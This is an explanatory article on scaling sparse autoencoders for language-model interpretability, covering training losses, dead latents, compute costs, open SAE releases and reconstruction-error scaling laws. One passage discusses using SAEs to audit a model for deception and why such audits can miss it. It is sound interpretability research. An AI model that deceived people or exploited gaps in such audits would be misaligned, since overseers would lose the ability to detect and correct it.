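# Scaling sparse autoencoders: do wider dictionaries keep yielding useful features?

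## Sparse autoencoders and what their width means

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It takes a vector of numbers from inside the model and rewrites it as a weighted sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Researchers hope that each entry represents something a person can recognise, such as text in Arabic script or a mention of the Golden Gate Bridge. SAEs are used in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain neural networks by breaking them into parts simple enough to study one at a time. An SAE's width is the number of entries in its dictionary. Widths have grown from hundreds to tens of millions, and researchers disagree about whether increasing them further adds useful new entries or only divides the old ones more finely.

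### Activations, features and superposition

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a vector for each token, layer by layer. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe this vector, the residual stream, as a running sum. It starts as a vector that encodes the token itself. Each layer applies a linear map to it, computes an output from the result, and adds that output to the stream. The residual stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Its value at a given layer and token is one kind of activation, and the kind most SAEs work on.

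The individual coordinates of the residual stream have no special meaning, because rotating the whole space, along with the weights that read from it and write to it, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. Neurons in the model's multilayer perceptron (MLP) blocks are a more natural unit, but in language models they seldom match a single clear property. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such neurons are usually called polysemantic.

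If single coordinates are the wrong place to look, directions may be the right one. According to the linear representation hypothesis, a model represents each feature, meaning a property of the input such as "mentions a dog", as a direction in activation space. An activation $x$ is then a sum

$$x = z_1 a_1 + z_2 a_2 + \dots + z_M a_M,$$

where $a_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $z_i$ is how strongly that feature is present, and $M$ is the number of features. Only this last step has to be linear. Working out whether a text mentions a dog can take any amount of non-linear computation.

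How far the hypothesis holds is unsettled. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) separates a strong form, in which all features are directions, from a weak form, in which some are. Many examples support the weak form, including the sentiment of film reviews and the latitude and longitude of places. Several studies have found evidence against the strong form, with days of the week and months of the year arranged in circles and numbers arranged in spirals. Much of the work on SAEs assumes the hypothesis without testing it. An SAE can represent features only as directions, and *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that it may approximate one curved feature with many directions, so some of the entries in a wide dictionary could be pieces of a single curve.

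The reason for wanting more directions than dimensions is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions. A space of $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with $d$. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that small networks use this extra room. The experiments trained networks to represent five artificial features in two dimensions and varied how often each feature appeared. When features were usually present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four of them as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. The drawback is interference, which makes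 a feature's neighbours look slightly active when only that feature is active. Rare features are seldom active together, so storing more of them can be worth the interference.

In theory, there is hardly any practical limit on how many features a layer can hold. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, considered a layer that must hold $m$ features, with at most $k$ present in any one input, so that a linear readout recovers each to within a fixed error. They proved that on the order of $k^2 \log m$ dimensions are enough, and that nearly that many are necessary. For a fixed $k$, the number of features can therefore grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. With a non-linear decoder, the requirement drops to about $k \log(m/k)$ dimensions. These results concern capacity, and nobody knows how many features a real model actually holds, so researchers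 have to choose the width of a dictionary themselves.

### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

If activations are sparse sums of directions, one can try to find a dictionary that has more entries than the activations have dimensions and can reconstruct each activation from only a few entries. Statisticians call this sparse dictionary learning, and finding the right few entries exactly is computationally intractable. An SAE approximates the solution with less computation. Bricken and colleagues preferred it to stronger algorithms partly because it can handle billions of data points. They also worried that a stronger algorithm might find features that the model itself cannot access.

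In the notation of Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, an SAE with $n$ units takes an activation $x$ of dimension $d$ and computes

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{pre}}.$$

The formula on the left is the encoder. It subtracts a learned offset, scores the result against $n$ learned directions, adds a bias to each score and sets negative scores to zero (the ReLU function). The formula on the right is the decoder, which multiplies each score by a direction of its own and adds everything up to give the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. Each of the $n$ units is called a latent. Many papers also call latents "features", but a separate word is useful because what an SAE learns need not match anything the language model represents.

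Training adjusts the weights and biases to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1 .$$

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the latents' values times a constant $\lambda$, and it pushes most of those values to zero. Training could lower the penalty without making more values zero, by shrinking the values and lengthening the decoder directions to compensate. To prevent this, researchers either keep the directions at a fixed length or multiply each value by its direction's length inside the penalty, as *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) does.

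The L1 penalty increases with the size of each active value, so it shrinks even the values that ought to be large. Gao and colleagues therefore used a TopK encoder, $z = \mathrm{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}))$, which keeps the $k$ largest scores and sets the rest to zero. The loss is then the reconstruction error alone. The researcher also sets the number of active latents directly instead of tuning $\lambda$ by trial and error, which makes it easier to compare dictionaries of different widths at the same sparsity.

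The width of an SAE is its number of latents, $n$. The expansion factor is $n/d$, so a dictionary of 4,096 latents for a 512-dimensional activation has an expansion factor of 8. L0 is the average number of latents active on a token, and a lower L0 means a sparser code. Papers usually report reconstruction error as a share of the activations' variance, so an SAE that explains 65% of the variance has an error of 35%. A dead latent is one that never fires over a long sample, which Templeton and colleagues set at 10 million tokens. Dead latents take up memory and computation but contribute nothing. Without countermeasures, Gao and colleagues saw them reach 90% of a dictionary, so an SAE's width can be much larger than the number of latents that fire.

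### An example in two dimensions

Suppose an SAE with three latents is applied to a two-dimensional activation, which gives an expansion factor of 1.5. Its decoder directions have length one and point 120 degrees apart: $d_1 = (1, 0)$, $d_2 = (-0.5, 0.87)$ and $d_3 = (-0.5, -0.87)$. The encoder uses the same directions, and all biases are zero. Shi and colleagues work through this arrangement, which also appeared in the trained toy networks of 2022.

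Suppose the model represents one feature along each direction, and only the second is present, with strength 2. The activation is $2 d_2$, or about $(-1, 1.73)$, and the encoder's scores are $-1$, $2$ and $-1$. The ReLU sets the negative scores to zero, leaving $(0, 2, 0)$, and the decoder returns $2 d_2$. The reconstruction is exact with only one active latent, even though the model represents three features in two dimensions.

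This example also shows shrinkage. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the exact answer of 2 gives a loss of $0 + 0.2 \times 2 = 0.40$. A value of 1.9 gives $0.01$ in error and $0.38$ in penalty, for a total of $0.39$, so training with the L1 penalty settles on 1.9 instead of 2.

If the first two features occur together, each with strength 1, the activation is $d_1 + d_2 = (0.5, 0.87)$ and the scores are $0.5$, $0.5$ and $-1$. Because the two features interfere, the decoder reconstructs only half of the activation.

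A wider dictionary can fix this. Suppose we add a fourth latent with direction $(0.5, 0.87)$ and switch to TopK with $k = 1$. On the combined input, the fourth latent has the highest score, 1, and reconstructs the activation exactly. On the earlier input, the second latent still scores highest. Reconstruction error is now zero on both inputs with a single active latent, which is a clear improvement by the usual metrics. But the model has no fourth feature. The new latent is a fixed combination of two existing ones, and anyone who took it for a discovery would misread the model.

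Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE using one latent at a time could reconstruct every activation perfectly by packing latents densely through the whole space, but it would contain no interesting structure.

### From small models to wide dictionaries

Two groups made the method widely known in autumn 2023. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, trained SAEs on the residual streams of two small open models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. They had a language model describe each latent from examples and then predict, from the description, where else it would fire. On this test the latents beat neurons, random directions and the output of older statistical methods, although the advantage had almost vanished by the final layer. At Anthropic, Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on the 512 MLP neurons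 of a one-layer transformer, using 8 billion activations and expansion factors from 1 to 256. One latent responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent fired. No single neuron responded in the same way, and subtracting the latent's contribution made the model worse at predicting Arabic text.

Both teams had worked with small models. Bricken and colleagues had chosen a one-layer model partly because it probably contained fewer true features, so a modest dictionary might cover them. A commercial model represents far more concepts, and Gao and colleagues, at OpenAI, reasoned that an SAE would have to be very large to recover all the relevant features. Templeton and colleagues say a major concern at the time was that the method might not scale to state-of-the-art models, and so might never contribute to AI safety. In 2024 both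 companies trained dictionaries with many millions of latents.

### What it would mean for extra latents to be useful

Doubling the width of a dictionary and training it again will almost certainly reduce reconstruction error. The added latents may represent rarer features that the narrower dictionary had no room for. Or they may be more specific versions of existing latents, which researchers call feature splitting, or fixed combinations like the one in the example. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) say the conventional view is that latents are unstable and split. They argue instead that wider dictionaries recover a growing set of lasting features.

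Part of the disagreement comes from the word "useful", which people use in at least three senses. Latents can be useful because they reconstruct the activation accurately, or because people can understand them well enough to describe briefly when each one fires. They can also help someone predict or change the model's behaviour, or audit the model for a property such as deception. Bricken and colleagues wanted all of these from a good decomposition, but said they had found no satisfactory single measure of success. The training loss covers only accuracy and sparsity, and Templeton and colleagues call it "only a proxy" for interpretable features that explain behaviour.

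The infinitely wide SAE shows that accurate reconstruction does not guarantee understanding. Even at realistic sizes, Gao and colleagues considered it unfair to compare reconstruction error across widths, because a wider SAE has a looser bottleneck and reaches a lower error more easily. One measure can also improve while another worsens. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model, letting more latents fire per token made latents harder to explain by simple token patterns, but it made individual latents better predictors of known properties such as sentiment.

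Accurate reconstruction also doesn't guarantee that an SAE helps explain the model's behaviour. Squared error rewards an SAE for capturing whatever varies most, even if the model makes little use of it. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment by Braun and colleagues in which an ordinary SAE had 593 latents near one high-variance direction, while an SAE trained to preserve the model's outputs and later activations had two. Scrambling the activation along that direction, anywhere after the first token, barely changed the model's output, so the hundreds of extra latents improved reconstruction without helping to explain the model's behaviour.

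A latent with a clear description is so persuasive that it makes the gap between understanding and behaviour harder to see. Shi and colleagues report a control by Korznikov and colleagues, who froze part of an SAE's weights at random starting values, or held them close to those values, and trained the rest. These SAEs scored 0.87 on automated interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones, so a good score is weak evidence that training found the model's own features. Tests that intervene on the model can better distinguish the two kinds of SAE. In a task where editing a few latents had to change which name GPT-2 small predicted, an SAE with a frozen random decoder did much worse than trained ones.

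An SAE can also preserve a model's outputs without preserving how the model computes them. Braun and colleagues found that SAEs trained only to preserve the model's outputs learned different latents from one random initialization to the next, and reached those outputs by different internal routes. This is a problem for anyone who wants to know how the model computes its answer, though not for someone who only wants to replace the activation.

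Someone auditing a model for deception has a stronger reason than most users to want a wider dictionary, provided that the extra latents cover what the narrower one missed. If no deception latent fires, the model may be honest, or the dictionary may lack the latent that would have fired. A latent that does fire on text about deception is also weak evidence by itself, because, as Templeton and colleagues warn, a model may know about lies, or be capable of lying, without lying.

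## Large training runs and what they cost

In May 2024 Anthropic published three SAEs trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, its medium-sized commercial model at the time, and in June OpenAI published one trained on GPT-4. Both laboratories had to keep millions of latents alive and pay to train them.

### The runs on Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4

Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on the residual stream at the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. They picked that layer because they expected to find abstract features there. They chose the residual stream partly because it has fewer dimensions than the MLP layer, so training takes less compute. All three SAEs had ReLU encoders and the same L1 coefficient, and each had an L0 below 300 and explained at least 65% of the variance. For the widest one, the team used a scaling-law analysis to choose the number of training steps that would minimize loss for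 a fixed compute budget.

Gao and colleagues trained their widest SAE on the residual stream five-sixths of the way through GPT-4. They used a TopK encoder and trained on 40 billion tokens of text, split into 64-token passages.

| Model | Width | Dead latents | Latents still firing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 1,048,576 | 2% | about 1.0 million |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 4,194,304 | 35% | about 2.7 million |
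| Claude 3 Sonnet | 33,554,432 | 65% | about 12 million |
| GPT-4 | about 16 million | 7% | about 15 million |

Anthropic's third SAE was eight times as wide as its second but had only about four times as many latents that still fired. OpenAI's SAE was half as wide as Anthropic's widest but had more latents that still fired. The two laboratories studied different models at different depths, so these counts don't show which of them found more features.

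The runs showed that SAEs can be trained at these widths, which had been in doubt, but OpenAI's checks on whether the results are useful were mixed. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with the SAE's reconstructions, the model predicted text about as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. They also looked at random examples of latents firing and found that many, especially in GPT-4, did not yet fit a single clear meaning. They thought better techniques and greater scale might fix this.

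### Why latents die, and how to keep them alive

A latent learns only from the tokens on which it fires. When the encoder sets its value to zero, the latent contributes nothing to the reconstruction, and a small change to its weights would not change the loss, so the gradient for those weights is zero. If training pushes a latent's scores so low that it never fires, the ordinary loss cannot reactivate it.

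Wide dictionaries are more prone to this because each latent is trained on fewer tokens. With 34 million latents and at most 300 active per token, the average latent fires at most once every 110,000 tokens or so. Researchers often train on batches of 2,048 or 4,096 tokens, so most latents would not fire in most batches.

OpenAI relied on two remedies. One is to start each latent's encoder direction parallel to its decoder direction, so that the encoder matrix begins as the transpose of the decoder matrix. To see why this could matter, take a latent that reads the direction $(0, 1)$ but writes the direction $(1, 0)$. On the activation $(0, 1)$ it scores 1 and produces the reconstruction $(1, 0)$, for a squared error of 2. With the latent switched off, the error would have been 1. Training will lower the latent's score on such inputs, possibly until it stops firing altogether. Now suppose that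 the latent reads and writes the same direction $w$, of length one. Its score is $w \cdot x$, and acting alone it changes the squared error from $\lVert x \rVert^2$ to

$$\lVert x - (w \cdot x)\, w \rVert^2 = \lVert x \rVert^2 - (w \cdot x)^2,$$

which is lower on every input where it fires. Training is free to move the two directions apart afterwards.

The other remedy, an auxiliary loss called AuxK, gives dead latents something to learn from. During training, the program flags any latent that has not fired for 10 million tokens. For each activation it computes the usual reconstruction $\hat{x}$ and the error that remains, $e = x - \hat{x}$. It then takes the flagged latents with the highest scores, typically 512 of them, and uses their decoder directions to build an estimate $\hat{e}$ of that error. The loss becomes

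$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \tfrac{1}{32} \lVert e - \hat{e} \rVert_2^2 .$$

The AuxK loss term trains dead latents to reconstruct what the rest of the dictionary misses. A latent that starts firing again no longer counts as dead. AuxK adds only about 10% to training compute because it reuses scores the encoder has already computed.

Gao and colleagues tested both remedies on an SAE with 2 million latents for GPT-2 small. With either or both, the number of dead latents rose sharply early in training and then generally fell. The 10-million-token rule also sets a rough limit on how rarely a latent can fire, because AuxK starts adjusting any latent that fires less often than that. A real but extremely rare feature could lose its latent this way, though the small coefficient reduces the risk.

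The TopK encoder does not by itself prevent dead latents. On GPT-2 small, OpenAI reset dead latents four times while training its ReLU baselines, which had about as few dead latents as the TopK models, or fewer. TopK helps at scale for other reasons. It sets L0 directly, which saves trial runs that take a lot of compute at 16 million latents. At an L0 of 128, its reconstruction advantage over ReLU also grew as dictionaries widened. And because the number of active latents is small and fixed, most of the arithmetic can be skipped (see the next part).

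*Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (November 2026) describes transposed initialisation and the AuxK auxiliary loss as the two standard mitigations for dead latents in TopK training. He, Shu and colleagues (2024), in *Llama Scope*, used transposed initialisation but no auxiliary loss. When they held the number of active latents fixed, some latents did not fire until halfway through training. So they began by letting 4,096 latents fire on each token, as many as the activation has dimensions, and reduced that number to the target over the first 10% of steps. They rarely had problems with dead latents, but their SAEs had at most 128,000 latents.

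The type of SAE still has a large effect on how many latents fire. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) compares TopK with JumpReLU, an encoder that gives each latent its own learned threshold and sets any score below it to zero. On Gemma 2 2B, a small open Google model, with an L0 of about 20, the share of JumpReLU latents that fired on the evaluation text was 62% at a width of 4,096, 41% at 16,384 and 22% at 65,536. For TopK the shares were 99.8%, 98.6% and 90.3%. Some of the silent latents may fire only rarely, since the test used one evaluation set. Even so, the widest JumpReLU dictionary was 16 times as wide as the narrowest but had less than six times as many firing latents.

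In experiments on artificial data, *SynthSAEBench* (2026) found that dead latents increased when L0 fell to 15, even with an auxiliary loss. The problem was worst in Matryoshka SAEs, which learn to reconstruct the activation from nested subsets of their latents. The dead latents fired occasionally, but too rarely to count as alive, which suggested that training had settled into a poor solution. An auxiliary loss adapted to the Matryoshka design left fewer dead latents.

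### Weights, compute and storage

An SAE with $n$ latents on $d$-dimensional activations has $nd$ weights in its encoder and $nd$ in its decoder, so about $2nd$ in all. The biases add only another $n + d$. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published the dimension of its model's residual stream, so take $d = 4{,}096$ as an illustration. A dictionary of $2^{24}$ latents, or 16.8 million, then has

$$2 \times 16{,}777{,}216 \times 4{,}096 \approx 137 \text{ billion}$$

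weights. At four bytes each, they fill 550 gigabytes. Training also has to hold a gradient and two running averages for each weight if it uses Adam, the usual optimiser, which brings the total to about 2.2 terabytes. That is the memory of 28 GPUs with 80 gigabytes each, before any data goes in.

A wide SAE can have more parameters than the language model it is trained on. Gemma 2 2B has about 2.6 billion parameters and a residual stream of 2,304 dimensions. An SAE with about a million latents for just one of its 26 layers has 4.8 billion weights, almost twice as many as the whole model.

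Templeton and colleagues note that training compute grows with width times the number of training steps if the input dimension and other settings stay the same. A wider dictionary usually also needs more steps, so the compute needed to train it fully rises faster than its width. OpenAI did not have enough compute to train the 16-million-latent SAE until its error stopped falling.

Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) report in *Gemma Scope*, Google DeepMind's first large suite of SAEs, that an SAE with 131,000 latents could process a batch of 4,096 tokens in 45 milliseconds on eight TPUv3 chips, an older type of Google AI processor. At that speed, 8 billion tokens take about a day. If compute scales with width times steps, a million-latent SAE trained on 16 billion tokens would need 16 times as much. One with 16.8 million latents and 40 billion tokens would need 640 times as much,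 or nearly two years on the same eight chips.

OpenAI reduced the compute needed for training by exploiting sparsity. An ordinary training step involves about six large matrix multiplications, counting the forward pass and the gradients. In the first, the encoder has to score every latent, but the other five can skip latents whose value is zero. OpenAI wrote GPU routines that do this, which in theory reduces compute by up to sixfold, and found that the encoder's scoring then took up much of the remaining compute. With $d = 4{,}096$, scoring 16.8 million latents takes about 137 billion arithmetic operations per token, or $5.5 \times 10^{21}$ over 40 billion tokens.

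The team also divided the SAE into 512 shards. In the illustration, each shard would hold 32,768 latents and 268 million weights, about the size of an ordinary research SAE. The processors compare the highest-scoring latents from every shard to find the top $k$ overall. This communication takes time, so OpenAI spread it over very large batches, usually of 131,072 tokens. According to Gao and colleagues, a naive implementation could be ten times slower at the largest widths.

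Researchers also hoped to cut the encoder's share of the computation by borrowing from mixture-of-experts models, in which a small router sends each token to only a few parts of the network. An SAE built this way would score only part of its dictionary for each token. *The Router Already Knows* (2026) tried a version that scored one-sixteenth as many latents as the SAE it was compared with, but it took 1.10 to 1.12 times as much processor time to train. The overhead might come from moving data or from many small multiplications, and better software might remove it.

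Before training can start, researchers must run the language model and collect its activations. For Gemma 2 9B, the activations from 8 billion tokens at one place in one layer fill about 100 tebibytes. Lieberum and colleagues stored about 20 pebibytes in total. Keeping the data on disk for 10 to 100 days was typically at least ten times cheaper than generating it again.

The compute and storage needed to collect activations depend on the language model, not on the width of the SAE. In *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale*, the interpretability company Goodfire describes collecting activations from Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model with about a trillion parameters. Collecting them for 3 billion tokens from one layer took six hours on 80 GPUs and produced about 33 terabytes of compressed data. A simpler approach on the same hardware would have taken most of a week.

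Small SAEs take little compute to train. In *Aligned Training* (2026), training an SAE with 4,000 to 65,000 latents on 50 million tokens takes about 13 minutes on one Nvidia H100 GPU. Most academic experiments on width use dictionaries of roughly this size, so their results may not carry over to dictionaries hundreds of times wider.

### Open releases from Gemma Scope to Qwen-Scope

Anthropic's and OpenAI's widest dictionaries each cover one layer of a private model. A researcher who wants to follow a computation through a model needs SAEs at many layers, because an SAE trained at one layer generally cannot be used at another. For a 40-layer model with $d = 4{,}096$, dictionaries of 16.8 million latents at every layer would need 5.5 trillion weights in total. The laboratories that released open suites trained many narrower SAEs instead.

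In August 2024, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a set of SAEs trained on every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Each layer has SAEs for the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream. The main release contains more than 400 SAEs with over 30 million latents in total, slightly fewer than Anthropic put into a single dictionary. Training used more than 20% of the compute used to train GPT-3. Most of the SAEs have between 16,000 and 131,000 latents. Google DeepMind also trained SAEs with a million latents at three layers of each model, and SAEs with a range of intermediate widths at one layer of each so that others could study feature splitting. Lieberum and colleagues argued that covering every layer and sublayer was essential for ambitious work such as circuit analysis, which traces how parts of a model act together.

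Llama Scope followed in October 2024 with 256 SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B, an open Meta model. Its widths of 32,000 and 128,000 are 8 and 32 times the dimension of the residual stream. A quarter of the 256 are transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict an MLP block's output from its input. He, Shu and colleagues offered two widths at each site partly because studies of feature splitting and very rare features need dictionaries of different sizes.

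In December 2025, Google DeepMind released a much larger suite for Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Its announcement, *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), reports about 110 petabytes of stored data and over 1 trillion trained parameters. Every layer has SAEs with 16,000 and 256,000 latents. Four layers of each model also have residual-stream SAEs with a million latents.

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) put much of the added effort in *Gemma Scope 2* into training dictionaries that span several layers, so that one latent can help reconstruct activations at its own layer and at later ones. Such a dictionary needs decoder weights for every pair of layers it connects, so its parameter count grows with the square of the number of layers, as does its compute in a simple implementation. Sparse routines like OpenAI's reduced the growth in compute to roughly linear, but the team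 still trained dictionaries covering a whole model only for the two smallest models, with 270 million and 1 billion parameters.

*Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes a suite of SAEs that Alibaba's Qwen team released in May 2026 for seven of its models. The suite covers the residual stream at every layer, with 544 SAEs and about 37 million latents in total. With AuxK, almost all of the SAEs finished training with a negligible number of dead latents. The standard width is 16 times the dimension of the residual stream, or between 32,000 and 80,000 latents. For the two mixture-of-experts models, the team added SAEs with 64 times that dimension, or 128,000 latents, to capture finer-grained features.

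A month later, another Alibaba group trained SAEs on three instruction-tuned Qwen3 models for *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Their dictionaries were even narrower, with widths of 16,000 and 65,000.

| Release | Language models | Widths | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope, August 2024 | Gemma 2, 2B to 27B | 16K to 1M | several levels |
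| Llama Scope, October 2024 | Llama 3.1 8B | 32K and 128K | about 50 |
| Gemma Scope 2, December 2025 | Gemma 3, 270M to 27B | 16K to 1M | 10 to 150 |
| Qwen-Scope, May 2026 | seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models | 32K to 128K | 50 or 100 |
| Qwen3-Instruct SAE, June 2026 | Qwen3, 1.7B to 8B | 16K and 65K | 80 or 160 |

### Why widths stopped growing

The widest published SAE for a language model appears to be Anthropic's dictionary of May 2024, which has 34 million latents. The open suites reached a million latents in August 2024 and have not gone wider since. Recent research tends to use smaller dictionaries. For example, *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) trains SAEs with between 16,000 and 524,000 latents on Gemma 2 2B. Goodfire trained an SAE on its trillion-parameter model but does not state the width in its account. Laboratories may also have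 wider dictionaries that they have not published.

Cost is part of the explanation, but probably not all of it. The trillion parameters in Gemma Scope 2 would have been enough for seven dictionaries of 16.8 million latents at 4,096 dimensions, but Google DeepMind used them for more layers, more models and more kinds of dictionary. McDougall and colleagues write that they are interested in large-scale circuit analysis and in using SAEs for practical tasks, and "less excited about fundamental research into new SAE architectures". For most work on behavioural traits, the team recommends SAEs with about 262,000 latents, although it offers million-latent ones. For circuit analysis, it suggests that 16,000 may be better, because wider dictionaries give a richer analysis but can require a great deal of computation.

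These judgements were based on budgets and convenience, not on estimates of how many features a layer contains, so the halt at a million latents in open releases is only weak evidence that wider dictionaries would not yield more useful features. The builders may have stopped well before extra latents cease to help, or gone past that point.

One result from the Qwen3 SAEs suggests that extra width can do harm. He, Wang and colleagues substituted each SAE's reconstruction into Qwen3-1.7B and measured how well the model still predicted text. On attention outputs, the SAEs with 65,000 latents recovered the model's performance less reliably across layers than those with 16,000 at the same L0. At one early layer, the wider SAEs also explained unusually little of the variance. The team suspects that the extra latents split stable features into less consistent pieces, but also mentions optimisation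 difficulty. A wider dictionary could in principle contain the same latents as the narrower one and leave the rest unused, so its higher reconstruction error at that layer must come at least partly from training.

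## How reconstruction error falls as dictionaries widen

When training works, a wider dictionary reconstructs activations more accurately, and the improvement is regular enough to describe with a formula, called a scaling law. Researchers can use it to estimate how much error would remain in a dictionary far wider than any they have trained.

### The scaling law for GPT-4

A scaling law for SAEs can describe the lowest loss achievable with a given compute budget, even if training stops early. Lindsey, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic took this approach in April 2024, using a loss that combined reconstruction and sparsity. Gao and colleagues then applied it to GPT-4 using reconstruction error alone. They found that error fell as a power of compute, although the smallest SAEs did not fit the trend.

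A compute law mixes the effect of width with the effect of longer training. To separate them, the OpenAI team also trained SAEs of different widths until their error had almost stopped falling. For $n$ latents, of which $k$ fire on each token, they fitted

$$L(n,k) = e^{-0.50}\,k^{0.26}\,n^{-0.017-0.042\ln k} \;+\; e^{-1.32}\,k^{-0.085}.$$

Here $L$ is the reconstruction error as a share of the activations' variance. The first term shrinks as the dictionary widens, but the second does not depend on $n$ and so sets a floor on the error. The formula applies only when $k$ is much smaller than the activation dimension, because reconstruction becomes trivial as $k$ approaches that dimension.

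With 32 active latents, the law simplifies to $L \approx 1.49\,n^{-0.163} + 0.199$, which gives these predictions:

| Width | Error that width can remove | Floor | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.157 | 0.199 | 0.356 |
| 16.8 million | 0.100 | 0.199 | 0.299 |
| 75 million | 0.078 | 0.199 | 0.277 |
| 1.2 billion | 0.050 | 0.199 | 0.249 |
| infinite | 0 | 0.199 | 0.199 |

Each doubling of the width removes about 11% of the error above the floor, and halving that error takes about 71 times as many latents. The figure of 0.299 is a prediction because OpenAI never finished training its SAE with 16 million latents.

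Wider dictionaries also need more data. On GPT-4, the number of tokens needed to finish training grew roughly as $n^{0.65}$, where $n$ is the number of latents. Going from 1 million latents to 75 million would therefore take 16 times as many tokens and, if compute scales with width times tokens, over 1,100 times as much compute. Total error would fall from 0.356 to 0.277. This estimate may be optimistic, because Gao and colleagues note that the trend must eventually break. If tokens kept growing more slowly than width, each latent would end up with almost no data to learn from.

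Letting more latents fire reduces the error much more efficiently. According to the same formula, an SAE with 1 million latents and $k = 128$ would also have an error of 0.277, so quadrupling the number of active latents reduces the error as much as making the dictionary 71 times wider. But anyone trying to understand an activation then has four times as many latents to consider. The exponent on $n$ also grows in magnitude as $k$ rises, so widening the dictionary helps more when more latents can fire.

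### Why the error levels off

The formula fit the data substantially better when Gao and colleagues added a constant, which represents a nonzero floor on the error. They had initially expected the error to approach zero, because an arbitrarily wide SAE can reconstruct any activation.

Their tentative explanation is that activations contain parts with different amounts of structure, and that less structured parts are harder to compress into a few latents. To test the extreme case, they trained SAEs on 768-dimensional random noise. The error fell as $n^{-0.04}$, compared with about $n^{-0.26}$ for activations of the same dimension from GPT-2 small. Halving the error takes about 14 times as many latents at the GPT-2 rate and about 34 million times as many at the noise rate.

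If part of each GPT-4 activation behaves like noise, the reconstruction error for that part would fall so slowly that it would look constant at every width anyone has trained. The floor may therefore be a very slow decline rather than a true limit. The last row of the table gives the formula's limit as $n$ goes to infinity, and a real dictionary of unlimited width could have lower error.

Gao and colleagues found that, within a family of models built like GPT-4, larger models needed wider SAEs to reach the same error with 32 active latents, and the SAEs' error fell more slowly with width. This is plausibly because larger models represent more features at once, so 32 latents cover a smaller share of them. Experiments on small models therefore probably underestimate the width that a frontier model needs.

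### What the remaining error does to predictions

If an SAE fails to reconstruct 30% of the variance, the missing part could be important to the model or almost irrelevant. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with an SAE's reconstructions, GPT-4's loss matched that of a model trained with 10% of the compute, which suggests that the missing part matters.

A more common score for this experiment compares the damage from the SAE with the damage from setting the whole activation to zero. The SAE does much better on this measure, recovering 98.2% of GPT-4's performance, but zeroing the residual stream ruins a language model, so even a poor SAE scores high. The compute comparison is more informative. It does not mean that GPT-4 lost 90% of its abilities, because prediction loss improves slowly with compute, and a model trained with a tenth of the compute can still be capable.

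For SAEs that differ only in width, reconstruction error predicts well how much an SAE harms the model's predictions. At a fixed number of active latents, the two followed a clean power law. The relationship is less reliable across different kinds of SAE. On GPT-2 small, TopK SAEs harmed predictions less than other types with the same reconstruction error.

### Why some layers are harder to reconstruct

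OpenAI fitted its scaling law at a single layer of GPT-4. *The Geometric Wall* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) measured the error of 844 Gemma Scope SAEs, covering all 68 layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. With 50 active latents, error fell quickly with width in the earliest layers and more slowly in the middle layers. It fell faster again about five-sixths of the way through the models, where the exponent was within about 0.03 of the one OpenAI found at the same relative depth in GPT-4.

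The team related these differences to two properties of the shape that the activations form at each layer: intrinsic dimension and curvature. Intrinsic dimension is the number of independent directions in which activations vary around a given point. At the layers studied most closely, it was about 15 to 26, although the activations have 2,304 or 3,584 coordinates. Curvature is how far the activations bend away from a flat surface. An SAE adds up a few straight directions, which can only approximate a curved surface.

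Intrinsic dimension and curvature both change with depth, so the team checked whether they predicted anything that depth alone did not. They held out blocks of consecutive layers, also excluded the layers next to each block, and predicted how fast error fell with width in the held-out layers. Together, the two properties explained 83% of the variation in the 2B model and 96% in the 9B model. The best formula based on depth alone explained 18% in the 9B model and did worse than guessing the average in the 2B model.

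However, formulas based on depth extrapolate poorly, so they are an easy baseline to beat. Zaher and colleagues fitted a flexible curve in depth to all the layers, which left only about 1% of the variation unexplained, and geometry could not predict that remainder. Both models also come from the same family.

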